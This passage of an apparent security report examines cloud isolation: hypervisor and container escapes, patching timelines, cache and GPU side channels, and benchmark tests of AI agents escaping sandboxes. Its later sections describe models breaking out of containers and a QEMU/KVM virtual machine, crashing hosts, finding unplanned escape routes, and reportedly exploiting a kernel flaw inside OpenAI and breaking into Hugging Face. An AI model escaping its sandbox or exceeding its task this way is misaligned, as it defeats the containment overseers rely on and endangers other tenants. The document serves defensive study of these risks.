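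PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), the October flaw, raises the most doubt about the microVM design. It came out of a contest run by Vercel, a hosting company that puts each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai made Vercel's live sandboxes leak host memory in small pieces. On pwn.ai's own machines, set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and gained administrator control of it. Vercel said no contest entry showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

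According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the error was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker, and pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration. Amazon's engineers kept Firecracker small, but a tenant's network traffic still passes through the much larger host kernel. The kernel's developers fixed PwnEscape with a change that its author calls only "a defence in depth measure".

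Firecracker has also had a flaw. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described a memory error that could let an attacker crash the monitor or, under further conditions, run code on the host. The error was in optional support for PCI, which Firecracker's designers had originally left out. AWS says none of its services were affected, and thanks Anthropic for reporting the error.

It is getting harder to call all of these escapes human discoveries. Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in the PwnEscape research, while people directed the investigation, challenged the model's findings and tested the promising ones.

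### How rare an escape is

For ordinary containers, assumption 1 is false. Researchers keep finding escapes in the same few layers, and the second NVIDIA flaw was trivial to exploit once someone had described it. Tests by Marchand and colleagues showed that AI agents can exploit known container weaknesses too.

Virtual machines are harder to escape. A prize of $250,000 suggests that a full escape still takes unusual skill, and the two demonstrations on live clouds in the autumn only read memory. Several of the 2026 flaws also needed nested virtualisation, which a provider can choose not to offer. But Januscape existed for 16 years before Kim reported it, and anyone who had found it earlier and kept quiet could have escaped from a great many hosts until then. A year without disclosures is therefore weak evidence that hosts are secure.

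Escapes can also become much less rare as soon as a working exploit is public. A flaw that perhaps one person could use before disclosure can then be used by every tenant on an unpatched host. Assumption 1 can hold for that flaw only until the exploit is public, and after that the tenants' safety depends on assumption 2.

The public record omits some escapes that people already know about. Criminals and governments that hold a useful escape have every reason not to report it. Providers often publish flaws in their managed services only after repairing them, and sometimes long after. Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* feed describes an error that let a logged-in user run code on shared production servers. Google repaired it by 28 June and published it on 28 September. The backlog of unpublished findings from AI-assisted research may be even larger. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*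 reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had become published CVEs. Most of those findings probably do not concern tenant isolation, and some may be minor, but the gap suggests how many flaws can be missing from the public record.

Disclosures are even weaker evidence of how often attackers try to escape. Researchers pick their targets for prizes, publicity or curiosity, so the number of flaws they publish partly reflects how hard they looked. Incident investigations are a better guide. Exploits of every kind accounted for only 6% of the cloud compromises that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, SecurityWeek reports, compared with 16% for stolen credentials and 23% for voice phishing, in which the attacker persuades a victim by phone to grant access.

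Escapes can only be a fraction of that 6%. Most intruders have easier options, which probably protects shared hosts more than any property of the hypervisor does. However, AI agents did use a kernel flaw inside OpenAI in July 2026. Investigators also see only the intrusions that somebody noticed. Nobody has published a way to detect past attempts to exploit the November KVM flaw, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none happened.

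### The race to patch

Assumption 2 depends on how fast attackers and providers each act. The best-known measure of attackers' speed is Mandiant's mean time to exploit, the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives it as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, this now happens routinely.

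VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, gets a calmer picture from a different count. It examined 495 flaws that it added to its list of known exploited ones in the first half of 2026, and measured from the publication of the CVE entry:

- For 23% of them, the first evidence of attacks came on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.
- For another 15%, it came within the following month.
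- For the remaining 61%, it came later, in some cases more than four years later.

The median time nevertheless fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. So attackers got to the later flaws sooner, although they did not hit a larger share on the first day.

The two measures can both be right, because a handful of flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero while the median stays at 80 days. Both leave out every flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, so neither measures how likely a new hypervisor flaw is to lead to an attack. They do give a rough idea of how long a provider has if an attack is coming.

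Januscape shows the providers' clock in unusual detail, because several operators published their dates.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | −17 | Kernel developers merge the repair into the main Linux source |
| 4 July | −2 | Stable kernels with the repair appear |
| 6 July | 0 | Kim's disclosure appears with a working exploit; Google announces live patching |
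| 7 July | 1 | OVHcloud receives an alert and has its own patched kernel by evening |
| 8 July | 2 | OVHcloud restarts its first hosts, in Sydney |
| 11 July | 5 | Every Ubuntu release still awaits its repair |
| 14 July | 8 | DigitalOcean finishes |
| 15 July | 9 | Deadline for research-computing sites in the EGI federation |
| About 17 July | 11 | OVHcloud finishes |

The exploit was public from the first day. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned users that Talos Linux, which their clusters run on, had no patched release. EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) called for urgent action on machines open to ordinary users, including container hosts and notebook servers, and threatened to suspend sites that missed its deadline.

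Levrard (2026), in *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*, explains why OVHcloud, a determined provider, still needed a week and a half to patch its hosts. It had tens of thousands of them, running about a million virtual machines. In the company's own test, the exploit crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes. OVHcloud rejected live patching because that would have meant loosening the kernel's own protections. Turning off nested virtualisation would have broken the tool it uses to move running machines between hosts, and moving every customer to a patched host first would have taken months.

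So OVHcloud restarted everything without waiting for customers' consent. On the first night, 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts failed to come back on their own. Some virtual machines did not restart with their hosts, and several lost data because the restart interrupted a disk write. At first the company did not post its progress on a public status page. Levrard argues that announcing more while hosts were still vulnerable would have prompted some customers to try the exploit.

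According to Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice*, DigitalOcean relied mostly on live patches, but several hundred hosts with older kernels needed separate treatment, which helped stretch the work to eight days.

By VulnCheck's figures, 11 days is fast enough to get ahead of the first attack on at least 61% of the flaws that attackers eventually use. It is too slow for the 23% that they use by the day of publication, and for some of the 15% that they first use within the following month. It was also too slow to protect against crashes through Januscape, because anybody could crash an unpatched host from day 0. A full takeover was harder. OVHcloud knew of no public code for it, although *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) mentions reports that a complete exploit existed.

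Assumption 2 is that providers patch a flaw before attackers *can* use it, and for Januscape that was false at OVHcloud and DigitalOcean. There are no reports that anybody used it against either company during that time. The tenants were safe because nobody with the exploit chose to attack, which is much weaker protection than patching in time.

Written deadlines would have made little difference here. Modal's run from the day a fix becomes available. If a provider with the same policy had started counting on 4 July, it would have had to finish patching by 5 July, before the disclosure, for a critical rating, or by 11 July for a high one. But Ubuntu hosts had no official package to install on 11 July, so the provider could say that the deadline period had not begun. The rating is also uncertain, because Arnold lists published scores for Januscape from 7.8 to 9.3, on both sides of the usual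 line between high and critical. Scores for the November KVM flaw differed even more. The Hacker News reports that the Linux kernel's own team scored it 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6, a medium rating that would allow a month under Modal's policy.

Counting from disclosure also understates how long systems were exposed. The Januscape fix was in public source code for 17 days before Kim's announcement, and the fix for the November flaw for 16 days before its disclosure. An attacker who understood either fix could have started work during that time, when most operators had no reason to hurry. An agent could examine every change as it arrives, whereas a person would have to spot the security fix among thousands of routine changes.

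Container hosts stayed exposed to known flaws for longer than hypervisors did in 2026. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a kernel flaw disclosed in late April, lets an ordinary user become administrator and may allow an escape from a container. Google listed repaired versions for its Kubernetes service within four days of its first bulletin. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) gave repair dates of 15 and 19 May for Fargate, more than two weeks after Google's bulletin. SageMaker notebooks got the repair only if their owners created or restarted them after 15 May. For Fragnesia, a related flaw, Google published its bulletin on 14 May and added the repaired versions for clusters running Ubuntu on 16 July, 63 days later. Such a cluster usually belongs to a single customer, so the delay mattered most to software vendors that run their own customers' code on these clusters.

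Providers can fix a flaw before it becomes public if researchers warn them early enough. In August, DigitalOcean had to restart about 1,600 hosts in 12 regions because of a flaw in AMD processors, and Lisko says it finished before the flaw became public. This works only while everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. Akamai's *"DirtyFrag" (CVE-2026-43500, CVE-2026-43284) Mitigations* reported that in May an independent researcher published details of Dirty Frag, another relative of Copy Fail, before Linux distributions could supply new kernels. Operators then faced a reliable public attack with no kernel update to install.

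## Side-channel experiments on public clouds and shared GPUs

Tenants on a patched hypervisor still share a processor, and one can sometimes learn another's secrets without escaping its virtual machine. The attacker needs co-residence with the victim and a readable signal, meaning some trace of the victim's work that depends on a secret and reaches the attacker through hardware they share.

Much of the research concerns caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. Each of a processor's cores, or computing units, has its own caches, and groups of cores share a larger one called the last-level cache. When the victim uses the shared cache, a neighbour's program slows down slightly. If the victim's program does different work for a 1 in an encryption key than for a 0, those delays can reveal the key. Other attacks exploit speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before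 it knows whether the program needs it or is allowed to do it. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces stay in the cache. This kind of attack became famous in 2018, when Spectre and Meltdown were made public.

Assumption 3 was that all this takes more effort than attackers will spend, because placement is unpredictable, programs are short-lived and other tenants create noise in the shared cache. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that AWS's paper on the security of its virtual machines ruled out one main type of last-level cache attack as impractical.

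### Reaching the victim's machine

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, ran the first study of this kind on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. They started a victim machine from one account and 20 attacking machines from another a few minutes later. In 12 of 30 trials, or 40%, at least one of the 20 was placed on the same hardware as the victim. A small machine cost 10 cents an hour, so a trial cost a few dollars. The success rate stayed about the same when the attacking machines were started two days after the victim.

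A cruder approach did worse, reaching 141 of 1,686 public web servers (8.4%) after the researchers launched 1,785 machines over 18 days. The first 510 launches had already reached 90% of those 141, so the remaining 1,275 added little. The researchers also reached demonstration servers that the companies RightScale and rPath were running on EC2. A later attempt on an rPath server failed after several rounds, probably because its host was already full.

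Once the researchers shared a machine with another tenant, they could learn very little about it. On EC2 they could tell when the tenant was busy and estimate how much traffic its website received. They timed a user's keystrokes only on a laboratory imitation of EC2, and they recovered no encryption keys. They attributed these limits to, among other things, the unknown load from other tenants and the way the hypervisor moved work between cores.

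AWS replied in *MIT and UC San Diego researchers publish report* (2009) that it was rolling out safeguards against the mapping methods. It called the side channels hypothetical and said the researchers had tested them in a laboratory that did not match EC2. That criticism is fair for the keystroke experiments, but the traffic measurements came from EC2 itself. Providers later gave each customer a separate private network, which made the 2009 mapping methods obsolete. Ristenpart and colleagues had wanted a simpler remedy, letting customers pay for machines they share with no other customer, and AWS now sells this option.

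*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports 2023 experiments on Cloud Run, Google's serverless service, where an attacker has less control over placement than on EC2. The researchers used three ordinary accounts, one as the attacker and two as victims, in three American data centres. Each victim typically ran 100 copies of its program. The researchers compared an attacker who simply launched 4,800 copies of their own programs with one who had studied how Google assigns programs to hosts. The table gives the share of each victim's copies that shared a host with the attacker.

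| Data centre | Uninformed attacker, gVisor | Informed attacker, gVisor | Informed attacker, microVMs | Estimated cost of the informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 0% and 0% | 97.7% and 99.7% | 87.3% and 88.7% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 0% and 81.0% | 61.3% and 90.0% | 40.7% and 75.3% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% | 96.0% and 97.3% | $27 |

The uninformed attacker's results depended on luck, because Cloud Run tends to keep each account's programs on a preferred set of hosts, and two accounts' sets overlap either a great deal or not at all. The informed attacker always reached at least one of the victim's copies. In the largest data centre, that attacker's programs ran on 904 hosts at once, out of at least 1,702.

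The prices in the table are for an established account and don't include the many experiments it took to work out Google's placement rules. Cloud providers often limit new accounts, for example to ten copies of each program, and an account may need several months of steady use to get a higher limit.

Google received the findings in August 2023, classed them as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team, which suggests it saw the problem as misuse of a working product. Zhao and colleagues do not report a fix. They propose masking the hardware clock, which had helped them recognise individual hosts. Modern processors can do this for microVMs without added overhead, but under gVisor it would slow down programs that check the time very often.

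Providers can also change how they place programs. In *Kumo*, a simulator of serverless clouds, the choice of scheduling method changed the risk of co-residence by orders of magnitude for the same workload. This is encouraging for defenders because a provider can change its scheduler without replacing any hardware, though a simulation is weak evidence of how much the safer schedulers would slow a real cloud. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) describes a general way for attackers to find exploitable placement patterns on several serverless clouds, using only what an ordinary customer can see.

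### Reading a secret through the cache

In their paper on the last-level cache, Zhao and colleagues placed 52 pairs of their own containers on shared Cloud Run hosts, with one container in each pair attacking the other. The victim container signed messages with an outdated version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns enough bits of these numbers over several signatures can compute the private key.

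The attackers found a signal in 47 of the 52 pairs. They recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits from those pairs, with an error rate of about 3%. The whole attack took 19 seconds on average once the two containers shared a host.

The 19-second figure depends on favourable conditions. The victim's software had a known weakness that newer code avoids, and the researchers knew how its library was laid out, which told them roughly which part of the cache to watch. They could also make the victim sign messages by sending it requests, which is realistic for a public web service but not for every program. When they searched the whole cache instead, they found the right place in 74% of attempts, after about three minutes on average. Many serverless programs would still stay alive that long.

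The study also shows that noise and short program lifetimes had protected tenants. With the best earlier methods, preparing to monitor the whole cache on a noisy Cloud Run host would have taken at least 14.6 hours, far longer than a program typically stays on one host. The researchers' new methods removed that protection by cutting the time to 2.4 minutes, and they have since published their code. An earlier team extracted keys on EC2 in 2015, but its methods no longer work on current clouds.

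Zhao and colleagues tested only Google's service. They think AWS and Azure may also be vulnerable, because the methods should work on any modern Intel server with the same type of cache. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that customers never use the same core at the same time and, with one old exception, never share the smaller caches. It adds that most attacks so far have relied on sharing a core.

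The Cloud Run attack instead worked between cores, through the last-level cache, and AWS acknowledges that some sizes of virtual machine share that cache. An EC2 customer can avoid sharing by choosing a size large enough to have a cache to itself or by paying for a dedicated host. AWS also says it may move its cheapest machines between cores, which makes timing attacks harder. These measures are sensible, but the customers who most need them may be renting the smallest machines.

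An encryption library can close this leak more cheaply by doing the same work whatever the secret is, so that its timing doesn't reveal the secret. AWS says it has proved mathematically that secrets have a negligible effect on the timing of its own library, s2n-tls. Using such a library largely protects a tenant from the attack on OpenSSL, but most programs that handle passwords or customer records aren't written with the same care. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud vendors remain sceptical that these attacks are practical.

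### L1TF Reloaded and VMScape

L1TF, discovered in 2018, is a flaw in older Intel processors that let a virtual machine read whatever was in its core's smallest cache, including someone else's data. Intel fixed it in later chips. A complete software fix for the older chips would have slowed virtual machines badly, so providers chose partial fixes. They cleared the cache at certain moments and stopped different customers' virtual machines from running on the same core at the same time.

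In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues showed that these repairs were not enough. They combined L1TF with a common pattern in the hypervisor's code that is harmless by itself, and called the result L1TF Reloaded. They tested it from ordinary accounts on Google Cloud and AWS, with both companies' permission but no inside information from either. They rented whole hosts so that no other customer's data was at risk, and both companies confirmed that their shared hosts run the same hardware and software.

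On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the complete private key of a web server in another virtual machine. Anyone with that key can impersonate the website. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, but the time varied widely because the first stage alone could take from half an hour to three days. The researchers then tested the effect of noise, which had been one of the main reasons for thinking tenants were safe, by filling the host with programs that put a heavy load on its cache, disks and network. All ten runs under those conditions succeeded, in about the same time as before.

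The same attack on AWS read only harmless data about the host. Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory outside its own address space, so the attack could not trick it into loading that memory. Saidi writes in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data was not at risk and that they need to do nothing. The research group, VUSec, agrees in its disclosure report, which describes customer data at Google as "at direct risk" and AWS's security as weakened without direct risk to customer data.

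The researchers reported their findings to Google and AWS in May 2025 and published them in August. Both companies have since installed a fix for the exploited code, which has also been added to Linux, and Google has added a broader defence called address space isolation. Google paid the researchers $151,515, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given, according to WHY2025's *Spectre in the real world* (2025). The broader defence probably matters more than the fix, because Google tried in 2020 to remove every code pattern of this kind it could find from KVM and missed this one.

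Hertogh and colleagues developed and ran the attack on the two clouds over several months. Neither company's monitoring detected it, although Google had been looking for certain attacks of this type since 2018.

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a laboratory attack related to Spectre that reads the memory of the host program running a virtual machine. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that it read 32 bytes per second from a host running KVM and QEMU, fast enough to take a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes. The weakness affects recent processors as well as old ones. The paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering reprinted, includes AMD's Zen 5, and the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists some newer Intel processors.

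Linux distributions have released patches, and Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing defences can handle the problem on Intel processors. The kernel's documentation specifically names hypervisors like QEMU, so a provider that uses a much smaller monitor may have had less at risk. The laboratory test does not show how well the attack would work on any particular cloud.

### Shared GPUs

Research on GPUs is newer, and more of it was done in laboratories. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals. Some GPUs did not clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read data that another had left there. On an AMD graphics card, a single query to a language model leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

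That is an enormous amount of data for a side channel, and the attack does not need precise timing. The leak affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it on NVIDIA GPUs, which most AI clouds use. AMD responded with a mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side, but administrators have to switch it on.

GPUHammer (2025), by Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar at the University of Toronto, describes an attack that changes data in GPU memory. It uses Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip can flip bits in the cells next to it. The researchers produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000. A single well-placed flip cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from about 80% to below 1%. The attack requires the attacker and the victim to have data in the same GPU's memory,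 which can happen when a provider uses time-slicing.

NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which can repair single bit flips. On the A6000 this can slow AI programs by up to 10% and takes about 6% of the memory, so a provider that sells GPU time has some reason to leave it off. The researchers saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre model with a different type of memory. In 2026, GPUBreach used the same effect to gain control of the GPU's memory and then, through flaws in NVIDIA's driver, to escape the GPU and take control of the host.

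Giving each tenant a whole GPU does not remove every side channel. NVBleed measured activity on the link between two GPUs and worked across virtual machines on Google Cloud, where it could identify which of several characters a neighbour was rendering in a graphics program. That information is much coarser than the contents of a model or a prompt. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found a similarly coarse leak between GPU partitions. For now, flaws in the driver and the container toolkit are probably a greater risk to a GPU tenant than a neighbour's measurements.

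### What an AI agent could make cheaper

The evidence against Assumption 3 is strongest for co-residence. On Cloud Run in 2023, an attacker could share hosts with most of a chosen victim's instances for about $25, so the assumption was false there for anyone who knew the placement rules and had an established account. Extracting useful data from the victim is harder. The cache attack required an outdated library, and L1TF Reloaded required an old processor, though Google was still renting out many of those.

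Attackers also have easier options, and even Wiz's researchers gave up on shared-GPU leaks and turned to the container toolkit. Hertogh and colleagues knew of no earlier report of a realistic attack on a real cloud through these older processor flaws, which is consistent with attackers choosing easier methods. But two of the world's best-equipped providers did not notice months of the group's experiments, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

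The cloud experiments required more expert labour than anything else. Zhao and colleagues had to infer Google's placement rules without inside access, then invent faster ways of monitoring the cache. Hertogh and colleagues had to reconstruct the layout of hypervisors they could not inspect, partly by comparing leaked fragments with a similar system of their own and making educated guesses. They describe this reconstruction as manual work.

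Much of that work looks suitable for automation. Comparing fragments of memory with public source code is tedious, and so is repeating a placement experiment in every data centre. An agent could also adapt a published attack to each new processor or kernel version, which few people want to do. It is less certain that an agent could invent a new method, as Zhao and colleagues did, but it wouldn't need to reinvent theirs because the code for both the cache attack and L1TF Reloaded is public.

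People did this work in the Google and Amazon experiments, which did not measure how much of it an AI agent could do. The nearest evidence is PwnEscape, where GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reasoning behind a leak of host memory at Vercel. However, that leak came from a software flaw. A model can read source code and see whether a program crashes, but it has much less to learn from in a faint signal from a noisy cache.

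Other limits are physical, and intelligence does little to reduce them. L1TF Reloaded read about one byte per second. At that speed a gigabyte would take about 32 years, and even VMScape's 32 bytes per second would need almost a year. Slow side channels are good for stealing keys and passwords, which may give access to a database too large to copy through the channel. More copies of an agent would not speed up a given channel, though they could attack more hosts at once.

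An agent also cannot join a host that is full, share a core that the provider never shares, or observe a victim that isn't running. Short lifetimes are still a defence against the slower attacks. In L1TF Reloaded, preparing the host took about 11 of the 14 hours, and an attacker could do that before the victim arrived. The victim had to be present for the remaining three and a half hours or so. A serverless program that runs for only minutes would finish before the attack did, but many virtual machines run for months.

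An agent can leave a slow job running and return to it later, where a person may give up. The job might be carrying out an attack that takes from half an hour to three days, or using an account normally for months until the provider raises its limits. An agent that exceeds its task inside a large customer's account may not have to wait for higher limits, because the customer probably has them already.

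## Controlled tests of AI agents against containers and virtual machines

People did most of the work behind the escapes and side-channel attacks described so far. In 2026, several groups measured how much of this work an agent could do alone by putting a model inside an isolated environment, telling it to escape and recording what happened. Their results bear mainly on assumptions 1 and 2, that escapes are rare and that providers patch in time.

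### Containers with known weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 container escape tasks built by Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In each task, a model gets a command line in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. A file on the virtual machine holds a secret string, and the model succeeds if it submits that string. The virtual machine stands in for the host, so a model that escapes the container still can't reach a real host. The researchers told the models that they were in a container and had to escape from it, but not what weakness it had.

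Every container had a weakness, and all the weaknesses were already public, including Dirty Cow and the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024. Four tasks involve weaknesses in Kubernetes and related software, eight involve the container runtime or its settings, and six involve the host's kernel. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to one or two hours at level 5.

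Nine models first tried each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At levels 1 and 2, where the weakness is usually a careless setting, the large models escaped easily. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. Neither succeeded at level 4 or 5.

The researchers also told these two models which weakness they faced. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on the hard tasks and used far fewer tokens. GPT-5 started faster but ended up little better than before. An attacker's agent gets much the same help when a maintainer announces a flaw, so the danger from some models probably jumps that day.

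Some attempts failed because the model was reluctant to continue, so a low score did not always mean that the container was strong. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out, often after asking for authorisation or deciding that the task was impossible. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. An attacker can therefore look for a less reluctant model.

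During development, the models also escaped in four ways the researchers had not planned. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine, and two on other old kernel flaws that were easier to exploit than the intended one. The researchers closed these routes before the final tests. Real container hosts may have similar weaknesses, and their operators may have no transcripts in which to find them.

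Results improved quickly with later models. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Marchand and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and several other new models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, though the higher token limit may explain part of the gain.

Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had broken its own environment while running an attack. The same thing happened in 20 of 31 failures for Claude Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5. The crashes usually came early in an attempt. Marchand and colleagues count them as failures because a crash on a real platform would attract attention and cut the agent off. That is reasonable if the attacker wants data, but an attacker who only wanted to cause damage would have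 succeeded in the 18 cases where the crash brought down the whole virtual machine, which stood in for the host. On a shared machine, that would cause an outage for every other tenant.

### What repeated attempts add

The 40% figure is the chance that a single attempt escapes a container with a level 3 weakness. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance, an agent that made five attempts would have about a 92% chance of escaping at least once (1 − 0.6⁵). Many attempts cost about $1, so five at that price would cost roughly $5.

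However, 40% is an average over seven tasks, and the success rate can vary between them. At five attempts per task, it equals 14 successes in 35 attempts. A model could reach that total by succeeding on every attempt at two tasks, four attempts at a third and none at the rest. Five more attempts at each task would probably lead to escapes on the same three tasks. Mythos Preview's results look closer to the case where attempts are independent, because its failed attempts ended in crashes rather than from a lack of skill, and retrying worked on every task.

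Attempts against one well-patched boundary are much further from independent, because each attempt meets the same software. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the boundary contains a flaw this agent is able to find and use, and that if it does, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of at least one escape in *n* attempts is then

*q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ),

which can never exceed *q*, however long the agent continues. Take invented values of 5% for *q* and 40% for *p*. A single attempt succeeds 2% of the time. Somebody who measured that 2% and assumed independence would expect a hundred attempts to succeed 87% of the time. The true figure is 5%, because in the other 95% of cases the agent has nothing to find.

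This is the best argument that patching still works against an attacker who does not tire. It has limits, though, because *q* rises when somebody discloses a new flaw, when a better model comes out, and perhaps when the agent gets a week instead of an hour. An attacker who will accept any victim can also try many providers, whose hosts are in different states of repair, and those attempts are closer to independent. After the first success, the shared software helps the attacker, because the same exploit will probably work on every host with the same version.

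### Containers without an obvious mistake

Containers did better in a test by the security vendor Escape. The source is *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article on Help Net Security by Arnaud Fanthomme, a research scientist at Escape. There seems to be no separate study behind it, so outsiders cannot check the individual runs.

Escape put four Claude models in eleven containers and told them to read a file on the host. Nine of the containers were misconfigured. The other two were correctly hardened, one using runc alone and the other with gVisor added. Across 63 runs, with a budget of $2 per attempt, no model escaped from either hardened container.

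Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from the five easiest on its first attempt, each time in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents.

The result for the hardened containers is useful, but it rests on a few short attempts. When the stronger models could not find a way out, they tried between seven and 22 things and then stopped. An attacker willing to spend more than $2 could make an agent continue for much longer. Opus 5 faced each hardened container three times, and if the other models each faced each one once, the two containers together withstood about a dozen attempts. No escapes in a dozen independent attempts would still be compatible with a true escape rate of about one in five.

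It is also hard to know whether a container is correctly hardened. The industry coalition CoSAI (2026) describes a test in which nine leading models faced a sandbox with several layers of restrictions. Some found a gap in its system-call filter, a mistake that the Linux kernel's documentation has warned about for years, but the sandbox's builders had missed the warning. CoSAI does not identify the test or give success rates. It reports that newer models did not find the gap and suggests that safety training may be suppressing such discoveries. That would not protect a provider from a model whose safety training someone has removed.

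Isolation vendors have also begun to advertise their scores. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that a "properly configured deployment" of the company's own product had an escape rate of zero across all 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios. It says the product blocked 16 of the attacks outright. Of the other two, it describes one as a mitigated type of kernel attack and blames the other on an operator's mistake in sharing a storage volume. Operators' mistakes are a large part of what SandboxEscapeBench tests, so excluding one makes the claim of zero much less impressive.

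### A virtual machine on a developer's computer

In August 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits tested a stronger boundary using GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work that OpenAI had given it early access to. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, one of the firm's engineers describes telling the model to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine and read a file on the host. The host was an ordinary development computer running Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still gets security updates. After each success, the engineer updated the host and let the agent try again.

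| State of the host | State of the flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel missing recent updates | Januscape, which Kim had disclosed a few weeks earlier | The host crashed after about an hour |
| All of Debian 12's updates installed | One disclosed flaw and one repaired bug with no CVE number, both still present in Debian 12 | Escape |
| Newest QEMU and networking library, built from their developers' source code | Three zero-days, plus a kernel flaw that developers had repaired but Debian had not | Escape |

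Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attack crashed the host before the agent could read the file, so the test demonstrated only two complete escapes. The engineer has no doubt that the agent would have got the first attack working with more revision, and that seems likely.

The second escape is more worrying for assumption 2. The host was fully patched by the usual standard, since the engineer had installed every update Debian offered. The agent still escaped, by combining two bugs that the networking library's developers already knew about. One of them had no CVE number because nobody had labelled its fix as security-related. A commitment like Modal's, which sets a deadline for each level of severity, does not cover such a bug, which has no severity rating.

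In the third attempt, the engineer removed this advantage for most of the software, and the agent found new flaws. It worked for about 12 hours with little guidance, abandoned several approaches that failed, and linked four flaws into one reliable attack. It also found four flaws that it did not use. Under assumption 1, escapes stay rare because they require expert work, and this attempt is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can do that work.

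The set-up helped the agent. The engineer started it on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine from there, because a crash inside the virtual machine would otherwise have ended the session. The agent could therefore learn things about the host that a cloud tenant would have to guess. The engineer also restarted the host whenever it froze. The host ran without its usual protections against processor flaws, but that doesn't explain the escapes, because the agent tried to exploit the flaws and found the method too unreliable.

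In a further test against Firecracker, the agent used already fixed kernel flaws to freeze the host, but it did not escape. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". The result fits Amazon's reasons for keeping the monitor small, and it fits PwnEscape, where the weakness was in the host's kernel and not in Firecracker.

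A smaller demonstration in July also relied on outdated software. Researchers at Accomplish AI reported that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could escape a Linux virtual machine on a Mac through a kernel flaw. Kernel developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, although the headline calls it a zero-day. The escape worked on machines that had not yet received the fix, so it is evidence about patching, not about the discovery of new flaws.

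### From a disclosed flaw to a working attack

Assumption 2 depends on how quickly an attacker can turn a published flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 898 tasks drawn from real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent gets the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to develop an attack that runs code with privileges the agent shouldn't have. OpenAI's models were working on this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

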